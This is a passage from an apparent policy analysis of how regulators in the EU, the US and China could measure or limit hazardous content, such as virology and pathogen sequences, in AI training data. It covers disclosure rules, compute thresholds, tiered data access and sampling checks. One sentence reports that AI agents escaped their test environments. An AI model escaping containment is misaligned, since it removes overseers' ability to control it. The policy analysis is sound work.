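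The form would reveal more when a company modifies someone else's model and becomes the provider of the new version, because its documentation then covers only the modification. If the company had added 50 billion tokens of virology papers, the form would give that count, and an honest description of such a narrow dataset would almost certainly mention virology. But under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider only when its modification uses about a third of the original model's training compute. Training on the small set of papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models would take far less. A developer that adds the same text to its own model can include it in one overall token count.

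Providers of models released under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The duty starts only when a provider places a model on the EU market. Huijts notes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the Act. A developer knows its planned data mixture and compute before training begins, but the AI Office has no general right to see the mixture then.

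### Asking for the missing figure

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation or "any additional information" it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. This is the most likely legal route to a subject share, and it does not depend on the form. The Commission would have to state why it needed the figure, specify exactly what it wanted and set a deadline. According to Mondaq, an incomplete or misleading answer carries the same maximum fine as failing to publish a summary. A developer would therefore take a legal risk by understating its virology share, even if the Commission could not immediately check it.

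Whether the Commission could lawfully ask this question depends on the model. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce those risks, so the Commission could argue that it needs to know how much virology text was used to judge whether a provider assessed biological risk adequately. Other providers have to produce little more than documentation, a copyright policy and the public summary, and none of these requires a count of virology tokens. For these providers, the Commission could say that it was checking the description of the data's scope, or whether the provider should have notified it of a model with high-impact capabilities. Both arguments are plausible, but a provider could reasonably contest them.

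For models below the threshold, the scientific panel offers a better route. This group of independent experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. If the panel makes a well-founded request, the Commission can demand information that is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work, even if it does not suspect a breach. The panel is still new to this work, having held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

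### Data filtering in the Code's safety chapter

Providers of systemic-risk models send the AI Office some information without waiting for a request. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the part of the Code of Practice that applies only to these providers, which the Commission says are few. Signatories must assess risks including offensive cyber operations and help with building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they must also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before placing the model on the market.

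ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that, under the chapter, a signatory that judges a risk unacceptable must reduce it to an acceptable level before going further, and that filtering and cleaning the training data is one way to do so. BCLP lists other safeguards from the chapter, including changing the model's behaviour and releasing it in stages. A signatory can choose among them, and the chapter sets no limit on how much hazardous text may remain in the data. The chapter also mentions reviewing training data to inform risk assessment, but its example is a search for signs of tampering.

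A developer that filtered out the virology text would have good reason to report what it removed and how well the filter worked, while one that left the text in and relied on refusals would have much less reason to discuss its data. The AI Office would therefore hear most about training data from the companies that had already reduced the hazard, when a risk signal should draw attention to those that had not. Asking every signatory for the same figures, whether or not it filtered, would correct this.

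### Testing the model instead

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can do this to check compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, but only in models that already count as systemic-risk models.

The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "source code". The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026, adds model weights (the trained parameters), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to inspect or change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may also demand the same levels of access as the provider's employees have, and may require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the evaluation.

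Training data does not appear in this list. The Commission could argue that employee-level access includes it, since some employees work with the data. A provider would answer that the regulation grants access to a model and its elements, and that the text a model learned from is not part of the model. Nobody seems to have tested the point in court. If the Commission won, its experts could run their own classifier over the data to measure the subject share.

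The AI Office might learn almost as much from access to the weights. Evaluators could train a copy of the model on a small set of papers about hazardous biology and measure how quickly its scores rise. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted such training far longer than models with suppressed knowledge, so the test would distinguish filtering from suppression without access to the training data. It would be expensive, though, and the evaluators would have to store hazardous text.

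Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked the Commission to guarantee access to versions of a model without its safeguards. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He argued that testing only the released version may miss abilities that safeguards conceal. The adopted rules do not mention versions without safeguards, although employee-level access could include them.

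### Designating a model below 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51, the Commission can classify a model below the training compute threshold as posing systemic risk if it finds that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, benchmark results, the number of users, and the types of input and output, such as biological sequences. The Annex suggests measuring the dataset's size in tokens but does not define its quality.

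If Model A's developer raised virology from 0.05% to 0.5% of the training tokens, the dataset would contain 75 billion virology tokens, more than Model B's. To designate the model, the Commission would first have to learn about the change, which neither the public summary nor the documentation form would reliably show. It could do so through a request prompted by the scientific panel. It would then have to treat the added papers as evidence of the dataset's "quality", since they would barely affect its size. This reading is reasonable because specialised papers can teach a model more about a dangerous field than the same number of ordinary web pages, although "quality" more obviously refers to accuracy and cleanliness.

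Showing equivalence would be the hardest step. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. A model with Model A's size and training compute was competitive in 2024 but falls far short of the leading models of late 2026 in general ability. If equivalence means general ability, the Commission would fail however much virology the model had learned. If matching the leading models in one dangerous field is enough, the data could support a designation, but the Commission would still want test results in that field. The first meaning seems closer to the recital, under which thresholds and benchmarks should predict a model's generality as well as its risk. The recital also calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so a decision based on data alone is unlikely.

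The dataset criterion better fits a case where a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a leading one, which could give it similar general ability with much less computation. The quality of the data would then explain why the compute figure was misleadingly low. The recital partly covers this case by counting the computation used to generate synthetic data, but it doesn't specify how to treat a model that another company trained.

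No designation based on data appears to be public, and press coverage since enforcement began does not mention any designation below the compute threshold. The European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models mention capability evaluations, user numbers, scalability and access to tools as criteria, but not data.

The Commission also faces a circular problem. An evaluation for systemic risks could best show whether a model should be designated as having systemic risk, but Article 92 reserves that evaluation for models that already have that status. For models below the threshold, the Commission must find a compliance question to justify testing, rely on public benchmarks or ask the provider for its own results. A reported share would give the panel a reason to look more closely at this stage. The Commission could arrange this without a new law, because the Act allows it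 to amend Annexes XI and XIII by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

### Public or confidential

Requiring subject shares in the technical documentation would keep them out of public view. Oliver and Bommasani note that Article 78 of the Act obliges everyone who receives the documentation to protect trade secrets and keep the information secure. Independent experts who evaluate models must follow security protocols and the EU's rules on professional secrecy. If the Commission brings a case against a provider, the provider can see the evidence. But under the Implementing Regulation, normally only named outside lawyers and experts get the unredacted file, and they may not pass its contents to their client. Article 78 also protects public and national security interests, which would presumably cover details of hazardous data.

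One reason for secrecy is that spreading true information can create a risk, known as an information hazard. An attacker could use a public table listing the share of each model's training data that is about virology to choose which open-weight model to download. But the attacker could learn much the same by putting the published WMDP questions to each model, and at low shares measurement errors would make the table a poor guide. Publishing the names of datasets is more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, and a link to a well-chosen collection of papers would provide that data. For security purposes, the EU's public summary requires the wrong disclosure, since providers must name large public datasets but need not report subject shares.

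The case for publication rests on outside scrutiny. The AI Accountability Lab could grade providers' summaries, and embarrass the companies without one, only because the summaries are public. Nobody outside government will grade the confidential files. If a company published the virology share of its training data, it would commit itself to a figure that a former employee, a journalist or a researcher with access to the data could later contradict. Outsiders still could not strictly verify the figure, because they cannot recount the tokens in a private dataset.

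The Commission's experience with incident reports suggests that outside sources such as the press matter. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported in November that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed the required reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A confidential report on training data could have similar gaps, and the press would be much less likely to notice them because mislabelling a dataset causes no immediate harm.

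Uuk proposed a compromise for model evaluations, in which the Commission would publish summary findings with trade secrets removed. The adopted chapter on evaluations contains no such duty. A similar arrangement could work for training data. The developer would tell the AI Office the number and share of training tokens on each hazardous subject. Publicly, it would disclose only that it had reported these figures, which classifier it had used and whether it had filtered the data. Outsiders could then criticise the method, while attackers would learn little and the developer's wider mixture would stay secret. The Code already encourages providers to consider publishing parts of their documentation, so a willing developer could start now.

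Under this arrangement, the AI Office would still be the only body able to question the figures. Until August 2026 it could not compel access to any model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to one model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement about another. The Commission gave no details when asked how it would protect such access. This matters because a file describing every developer's hazardous data would attract thieves. The Commission is now building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

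Qualified people may be harder to find than test environments. Uuk thought there were so few independent evaluators that the Commission should accept experts straight from AI companies until August 2028. Checking what share of training data is virology requires a rarer combination of skills, because someone must read flagged documents and decide which would substantially help a person make a weapon. If the AI Office cannot hire or borrow such people, it will have to accept the developer's count.

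## The American threshold for models trained on biological sequences

From October 2023 to January 2025, the United States had a compute threshold that depended on what a model was trained on. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations.

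Biological sequences are strings of letters that represent genes and proteins. DNA is written with four letters and proteins with twenty, one for each common amino acid. A biological sequence model learns from these strings much as a language model learns from text, by predicting letters from the ones around them. Researchers use these models to predict a protein's shape, estimate the effect of a mutation, or design new proteins and stretches of DNA.

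### What the order required

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report on. Until the Secretary did so, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with more than 10^23 operations "using primarily biological sequence data".

Companies with models above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the weights and the training process from theft or tampering. They also had to report safety tests, including tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop. The order did not specifically require them to disclose what was in the training data. A company had to work out whether its data was mostly sequences to know which threshold applied, but it did not have to report the proportion or name the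 organisms the sequences came from.

The reporting duty for models applied to "companies", while the duty for large computing clusters applied to companies, individuals and other organisations. Read literally, the rule for models might not have covered universities. Universities produce most of the publicly documented AI models in biology, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*.

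### Why the figure was lower

The section that set the 10^23 threshold gives no reason for it, but other parts of the order suggest the concern was biosecurity. They called for a study of the biosecurity risks of models trained on biological data, and of the security implications of training them on the government's own pathogen datasets. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes tools of this kind, which can help design new biological agents, including viruses.

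The size of existing models probably also influenced the choice of threshold. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, covered nearly a hundred such models, the largest of which took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. A threshold of 10^26, more than 160 times that figure, would have covered none of them. The 10^23 threshold covered the largest model and was just above the next group, with more than a dozen models within a factor of ten of it.

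### Which models passed it

The model at 6 × 10^23 operations was xTrimoPGLM-100B, the only sequence model that Epoch AI named as over the threshold. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens of protein data, and the usual formula gives the same compute figure from those numbers. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotechnology company BioMap trained it in the first half of 2023, before the order existed. An American reporting rule would have had little power over its developers.

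Later models used more computation. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, reported about 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the largest version of ESM3, the protein model it announced in 2024. Evo 2, a DNA model that the non-profit Arc Institute released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. That is 22 times the threshold, but Evo 2 came out a month after President Trump revoked the order.

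These figures are less certain than those for language models, because biological models use many different designs and few developers report their compute. Epoch AI's 2026 database has 1,196 biological models, but only a small subset have compute estimates, which range from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. A compute threshold is even less likely to cover specialised models, which predict one property such as a protein's structure, because Epoch AI found that the top general protein models use roughly ten times as much compute as the top specialised ones.

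Epoch AI has also become more sceptical of compute as a guide in this field. Its 2024 analysis estimated that training compute for sequence models had grown 8 to 10 times a year over six years. A year later, with more than 360 models in the dataset, Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* described rapid growth until 2021 and a relative slowdown afterwards. The 2026 report gives compute less emphasis because progress seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data, and it suggests that compute may matter even less for abilities open to misuse. If that is right, the order covered the right field but used the wrong measure, and it should have included more than a single word about the data.

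### What replaced the rule

The Commerce Department never completed a permanent version of the threshold. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed quarterly reports for models above 10^26 operations. The Bureau planned to cover models trained on biological sequences later, in "a separate survey". It treats answers to its surveys as confidential, so the public would probably have learned little from that one.

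The government was meanwhile considering a wider category of models. Its October 2024 request for comments in the Federal Register, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, covered protein design tools, tools for designing viral vectors, and experimental simulation tools, regardless of how much compute was used to train them or whether sequences made up most of their training data.

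No federal rule appears to have replaced the order's lower threshold for biological models. These models fall far below the general thresholds, since the largest biological training runs use around a hundredth of the 10^26 operations in California's law. The European rules mostly don't cover them either, because a model that only predicts sequences is probably not a general-purpose model.

Federal policy since then has mainly concerned making biological data more useful for AI. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets. According to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the Department of Energy must vet outside collaborators and set uniform rules for their access to data. Those rules protect the project's own resources and do not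 require anyone to report a model. An article in Just Security argues that current federal initiatives still do not provide durable governance of biological data prepared for AI.

### The word "primarily"

The order did not define "primarily" or specify what to count. The word most naturally means more than half, but it could also mean the largest single part. Suppose a developer combines 3 trillion letters of DNA with 2 trillion tokens of English. If each DNA letter is one token, as in Evo 2, sequences make up 60% of the training data. If the developer groups the letters in threes, the same DNA becomes 1 trillion tokens and its share falls to 33%. The model would be trained on the same genomes in both cases, but it would clearly fall under the lower threshold only in the first.

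Reading "primarily" as more than half creates a much larger gap. Consider a model trained with 10^24 operations on 45% sequences and 55% ordinary text. It uses ten times the compute that triggers the rule for sequence models, but its developer would arguably not have had to report it. If the model has 10 billion parameters, it trains on about 7.5 trillion sequence tokens, while a pure sequence model of the same size reaches the threshold with about 1.7 trillion.

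The comparison depends on the two models being the same size. If the mixed model had 100 billion parameters, the same compute would cover only 0.75 trillion sequence tokens, fewer than the smaller pure model was trained on. The mixed model would still have used 4.5 times as much compute on sequence data as the pure model.

Hooker objects that a developer could avoid rules based on the data mix by keeping sequences just under half of the data. For example, a developer with a pure sequence dataset could add slightly more than the same number of tokens of ordinary text, which would roughly double the compute. The general threshold of 10^26 operations would then apply, so the developer could use almost 5 × 10^25 operations on sequences without reporting, about 500 times the threshold for a pure sequence model.

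For a run near the lower threshold, the extra text would be cheap. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental prices, another 10^23 operations cost about $70,000. Epoch AI puts the cost of a run of 10^24 operations in the high millions of dollars, which would imply several hundred thousand dollars for the text. Even the higher estimate is a small price for avoiding federal reporting, and the text might also be useful, since it could let people question the model in plain English.

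Developers also had ordinary reasons to mix biological data with other data. Galactica-120B, a language model for science that Meta released in 2022, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its training data included protein and gene databases. Epoch AI concluded that the lower threshold would probably not have covered it because biological data was a minority of its training data.

The same would be true of a general model trained on every known protein. Epoch AI estimated the public stock at about 7 billion sequences averaging 200 amino acids, or 1.4 trillion tokens. Leading language models of the time were trained on around 10 trillion tokens, so sequences would make up only about 14% of the data even if a developer included the entire stock.

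### A share, an amount, or both

A trigger based on the absolute amount of sequence data would close this gap, because adding text doesn't reduce the number of sequence tokens. But it would also catch tiny models that could not learn much from them. A third possibility is to multiply the share by the compute:

compute spent on sequences = sequence share × training compute

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × sequence tokens, so it depends on both the amount of data and the size of the model. The table compares the possible triggers for four hypothetical models.

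| Model | Training compute | Sequence tokens | Sequence share | Compute spent on sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences only, 10 billion parameters | 10^23 | 1.7 trillion | 100% | 10^23 |
| Mixed, 10 billion parameters | 10^24 | 7.5 trillion | 45% | 4.5 × 10^23 |
| General, 170 billion parameters | 10^25 | 1.4 trillion | 14% | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Sequences only, 100 million parameters | 8.4 × 10^20 | 1.4 trillion | 100% | 8.4 × 10^20 |

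The order's rule would have covered only the first model, and only once it went slightly over the threshold. A trigger at 1 trillion sequence tokens would cover all four, including the last, a small academic project by the field's standards. A trigger at 10^23 operations spent on sequences would cover the second and third models, put the first on the borderline and leave out the last. It keeps the order's number but replaces the "primarily" test with total operations multiplied by the share spent on sequences.

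The share of sequences in the training data still helps interpret a figure like this. The general model uses the most compute on sequences, but 86% of its training data was something else. A regulator would want to know this because the developer is more likely to test the model as a chatbot than as a tool for designing proteins.

None of these triggers distinguishes dangerous sequences from harmless ones. About 97% of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, come from cellular organisms such as animals, plants and bacteria, and about 2% come from viruses, only some of which cause disease. Removing every viral protein from such a collection would cut the compute spent on sequences by about 2%. A small model trained only on viruses would be far below any of these limits. A billion-parameter model trained on ten passes through a billion tokens of viral proteins would use about 6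 × 10^19 operations, less than a thousandth of the order's lower threshold.

Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, proposed a trigger that would cover models trained with very large amounts of compute on large quantities of biological data, and models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data. The first condition depends on the quantity of biological data, which avoids the question of whether a model was trained "primarily" on it. The second requires someone to decide which data is especially sensitive.

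### What Evo 2's developers disclosed

Developers can disclose how they handle hazardous sequences without a legal duty to do so, as Evo 2's developers did. They published the model's training data, code and weights, and explained that they had left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi). The exclusion does not cover viruses that infect only bacteria.

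The tests that followed showed that the disclosure was informative. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) reports that Evo 2 performed poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. ESM3 also did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Later studies found that fine-tuning can restore some of the ability lost through such exclusions, so the disclosure describes only the released model, not every model that someone could build from it.

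A regulator could not have learned any of this from Evo 2's total compute and the share of its training data made up of biological sequences. The model was trained entirely on such sequences, using well over 10^23 operations, so it would have looked like the kind of model the order was meant to catch. An otherwise identical model whose training data included the missing viruses would have looked the same.

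Outsiders can also check this exclusion more easily than the share of virology in web text. Sequence databases usually record each entry's organism, so a program can count the viral genomes in a published dataset without the kind of classifier used to guess what a web document is about. The exception is metagenomic data, which scientists get by sequencing everything in a sample of soil or seawater. This data often lacks detailed information about the source of each sequence.

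Openness on this scale is also more acceptable in biology than in the language-model industry. Epoch AI found that 46% of the models in its 2026 database share their training data. Many come from university groups, which have fewer trade secrets to protect, and Epoch AI knows little about the models that drug companies build for their own use. But only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment before release, and many of those were leading language models.

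### Grading biological data by hazard

If the hazard lies in a small part of the data, regulators could sort that part into levels. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed this in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, and Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues set out a detailed version the same month. They call the levels Biosecurity Data Levels. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers on the two scales do not correspond.

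| Level | Kinds of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data, the vast majority | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of who used the data |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread between species or escape detection | Accredited users |
| 3 | Data linking viruses that infect humans to traits such as transmissibility or resistance to treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure environment |
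| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced traits of this kind | Advance screening, with the strictest controls |

The levels rest on the assumption that a model learns abilities closely related to the information in its data. Bloomfield and colleagues rank data that links a sequence to its effects above sequences alone, because biology is too complex and noisy for a model to work out most effects from the genome. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can generalise that far, level 1 data would be more dangerous than its place in the table suggests, and the scheme would need revision.

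At levels 3 and 4, researchers would send their code to a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where the data would stay, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England, Wales and the United States already work with patient records this way, though not for large AI training runs. Developers who trained a model on the most hazardous data would not be allowed to remove its weights.

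The controls would cover only newly created data. Existing public sequences would stay public, including those in GISAID, an influenza and coronavirus database used by at least 38 of the models Epoch AI lists, so the scheme would not change what today's models could learn from them. The scheme's authors expect more effect on future models, because new laboratory data is expensive and takes expertise to produce, while computing power and code are increasingly easy to get.

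Although the proposal concerns access, it could also make disclosure more precise. A developer could report the number of tokens from each level, which would be far more informative than a total for "biological sequences". Evo 2's developers could have reported no viral genomes at level 1. The access logs would also give regulators an independent record of which data a developer obtained, which they lack for ordinary text. The logs would not cover existing public data or show how often a model trained on each file, but a developer that had obtained a level 3 dataset would find it difficult to report zero tokens from that level.

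Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules. Researchers would classify their own projects before collecting data, and committees would review the decisions by a fixed deadline, with a right of appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear rules because they consider existing policies, which require scientists to judge whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", too vague. But their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase, so the hardest drafting is still to be done. They leave the Board to name the virus families, data types and quantities.

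### Open science and its objections

Researchers who favour open data have a strong argument that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a March 2026 post by a University of Virginia researcher, examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic, though it calls the case for tiered governance compelling. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That would help once officials recognise an outbreak, but less in the days before, when scientists are still comparing a handful of unusual samples and nobody knows whether the outbreak is significant.

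Past experience with access committees also gives scientists reason to worry. The US National Institutes of Health screens requests for human genetic data to protect patients' privacy, and its committees can take months to decide. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at lines of research the committee dislikes, and they have little chance to appeal. The new proposal includes fixed deadlines and appeals in response to these problems. Secure environments would also be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one that small laboratories could use.

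The proposal shares some of the open-science position. It calls for governments to be wary of restricting data, partly because of free expression, and would leave most biological data open. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the endorsement more narrowly, as support for data controls in general, given at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Researchers who agree that some data needs protection may still disagree about which data belongs at level 3.

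Open-science principles can allow restrictions on access. Many research funders follow the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains that data can meet these principles and still carry access controls. For example, a database could publish a full description of a dataset, so that anyone can find out it exists, but limit who may download it.

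Another approach would control the finished tools instead of the data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, would match access to each tool's risk and have funders offer cheap computing to developers who take part. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier post by the same University of Virginia researcher, doubts that academic laboratories would adopt managed access widely, because they get credit for releasing tools and would have to pay to maintain a controlled service. Controls on data would shift some of the work of managing access from the people who build models to those who run the experiments.

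Some sceptics question whether any of these rules is ready. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons, told Axios (2024), in *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, that governments needed to understand what biological models can do before regulating them. Bloomfield and colleagues call their own levels hypotheses and ask for systematic tests of how including or excluding each dataset changes a model's abilities. For sequences and structures, researchers could train matched models with and without the data, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with text. For the highest levels, the same experiment would produce the kind of model the controls are meant to prevent, so researchers would have to run it in a secure environment or use safer stand-ins.

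## China's limits on harmful content in training data

China's standards for generative AI bar companies from training on data from any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, and require them to pass a random check of their whole dataset. President Biden's order gave no such percentage and relied on the undefined word "primarily". The Chinese limit mostly concerns political and social content, but a regulator could apply the same procedure to a hazardous subject.

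The rule appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the document sets out how to carry out the security assessment in China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI.

In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issued two national standards, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) succeeds the 2024 document and covers the whole service. *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) covers training data in more detail. Both apply to services offered to the public,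 so they would probably not cover a company that built Model B for its own laboratories.

### From one source to the whole dataset

The service standard and the data standard prescribe much the same sequence.

| Stage | What the provider checks | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | A random sample of the source | Do not collect if more than 5% is harmful |
| After collection | A random sample of what it collected from each source | Do not train on it if more than 5% is harmful |
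| Filtering | All the data, using keywords, classifiers or human spot checks | Remove harmful content |
| Final manual check | At least 4,000 random items | At least 96% free of harmful content |
| Final automated check | At least 10% of all the data | At least 98% free of harmful content |

In the final manual check, a sample of 4,000 items may contain up to 160 harmful ones, or 4%, so the limit for the whole dataset is slightly stricter than the limit for each source. A provider that took all its data from sources with 4.9% harmful content would have to filter it to pass.

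The standards give no sample size for the two source checks. If a provider read only 20 items from a source that was 10% harmful, twice the permitted share, it would find at most one harmful item about 39% of the time, and the source would pass. With 1,000 items, such a source would almost never pass. The suggested assessment method does not solve this problem, because assessors re-examine at least 10% of the provider's records of these checks rather than the sources themselves.

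The effect of the 5% limit also depends on what counts as a source. SAMR and SAC's service standard gives an internet domain name, a data provider and an open-source dataset as examples. If each domain name is a source, a provider must reject a small website full of forbidden material. If a web archive such as Common Crawl is a single source, that website hardly affects the archive's average, and its pages stay in the training data unless the filter removes them.

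The data standard also requires each type of data, such as code, images or text in one language, to come from several sources, each supplying at least 1% of that type. Read literally, this allows at most 100 sources per type. A large web crawl could not comply if each domain name counted as a source, so providers presumably define sources more broadly, which makes the 5% limit easier to meet.

### What changed between versions

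The 5% limit dates back at least to an October 2023 draft, which required providers to blacklist any source that exceeded it, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The 2024 document replaced the blacklist with the checks before and after collection. The 2025 service standard kept both checks, specified random sampling and added examples of what counts as a source.

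The sample sizes and pass rates for the final checks did not change, but the service standard now applies them to each modality separately. A provider that trains on text and images must therefore review at least 8,000 items, up from 4,000 in 2024. Under the data standard, the sample is still 4,000 items from all the training data.

TC260's 2024 document required the sample sizes and pass rates. The 2025 service standard moved them to an appendix marked "for reference" but kept the 5% limit in the main text. The data standard includes the final checks in its main chapter on evaluation. Its draft, SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), already had the final checks but neither the 5% limit nor the 1% minimum.

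The final data standard is also stricter about fine-tuning data, which should contain no known harmful content after filtering. Assessors check at least 10% of this data or 1,000 items.

### The listed harms and weapons knowledge

The service standard lists 31 risks, of which 29 count towards the limit on training data.

| Category | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, obscenity |
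| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, endangering someone's health |

The other two risks, inaccurate and unreliable content, concern services in fields such as medicine and finance. Much of the list comes from existing internet regulation. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* found that the prohibitions in the 2023 draft generally matched China's rules on online content.

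None of the 29 risks mentions weapons, pathogens or hacking. A bomb-making manual from an extremist group might count as promoting terrorism, and a catch-all item covers anything else that Chinese law prohibits. An ordinary virology paper would fit none of the 29 risks, even if it was useful to someone planning an attack. Model B's developer could therefore report that 0% of its virology text was harmful.

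The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to the risk that people might use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no limit on training data related to that risk. The 2025 service standard dropped the passage.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) recommends that developers select training data strictly, to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also recommends registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold. It therefore combines a recommendation about training data with something similar to a compute threshold. But it gives no figure for the threshold, no definition of sensitive data and no sampling method.

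*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's second version, from September 2025, also calls for excluding such data. That version warns that terrorists might obtain the same knowledge from a model that looks up documents, which filtering the training data would not prevent. The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expect China to turn guidance like this into binding standards faster than the United States would. They also say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and will probably remain so. TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after the framework's first version, so a weapons category with its own limit is possible.

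### Who checks and who sees the result

The provider can assess its own data or hire an outside agency. Under the 2024 document, an in-house report had to be signed by the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part. The 2025 service standard does not repeat this rule. The 2024 document also let a provider that failed a requirement submit a report if it explained the failure and how it planned to comply.

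Regulators see the result because providers submit the assessment report when they file their service, but none of the three documents requires providers to publish their pass rates. The data standard directs providers to publish the dates and content of changes to fine-tuning data over successive rounds, but its evaluation method checks only whether they recorded this information.

SAMR and SAC's data standard requires providers to label every sample with its origin, such as a web address or dataset name, and to give each training batch an identifier. These records could be more informative than the pass rates. A regulator with access to the labels could trace virology text to its publishers or run its own classifier on the data. That would reveal far more about the training mixture than the EU's documentation form does, although a label does not prove that the provider trained on the sample.

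Chinese companies may accept the sampling rule more readily because they helped write it. The organisations that drafted the service standard include DeepSeek and units of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. A pass rate also reveals almost nothing about how a company mixes its data.

It is less clear how strictly the authorities apply the standards. They are recommended, not mandatory, as the "GB/T" in their reference numbers indicates, and they contain no penalties of their own. Any pressure to comply comes from the filing process. In a note to its 2026 translation of the service standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release models.

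### What a sample of 4,000 can detect

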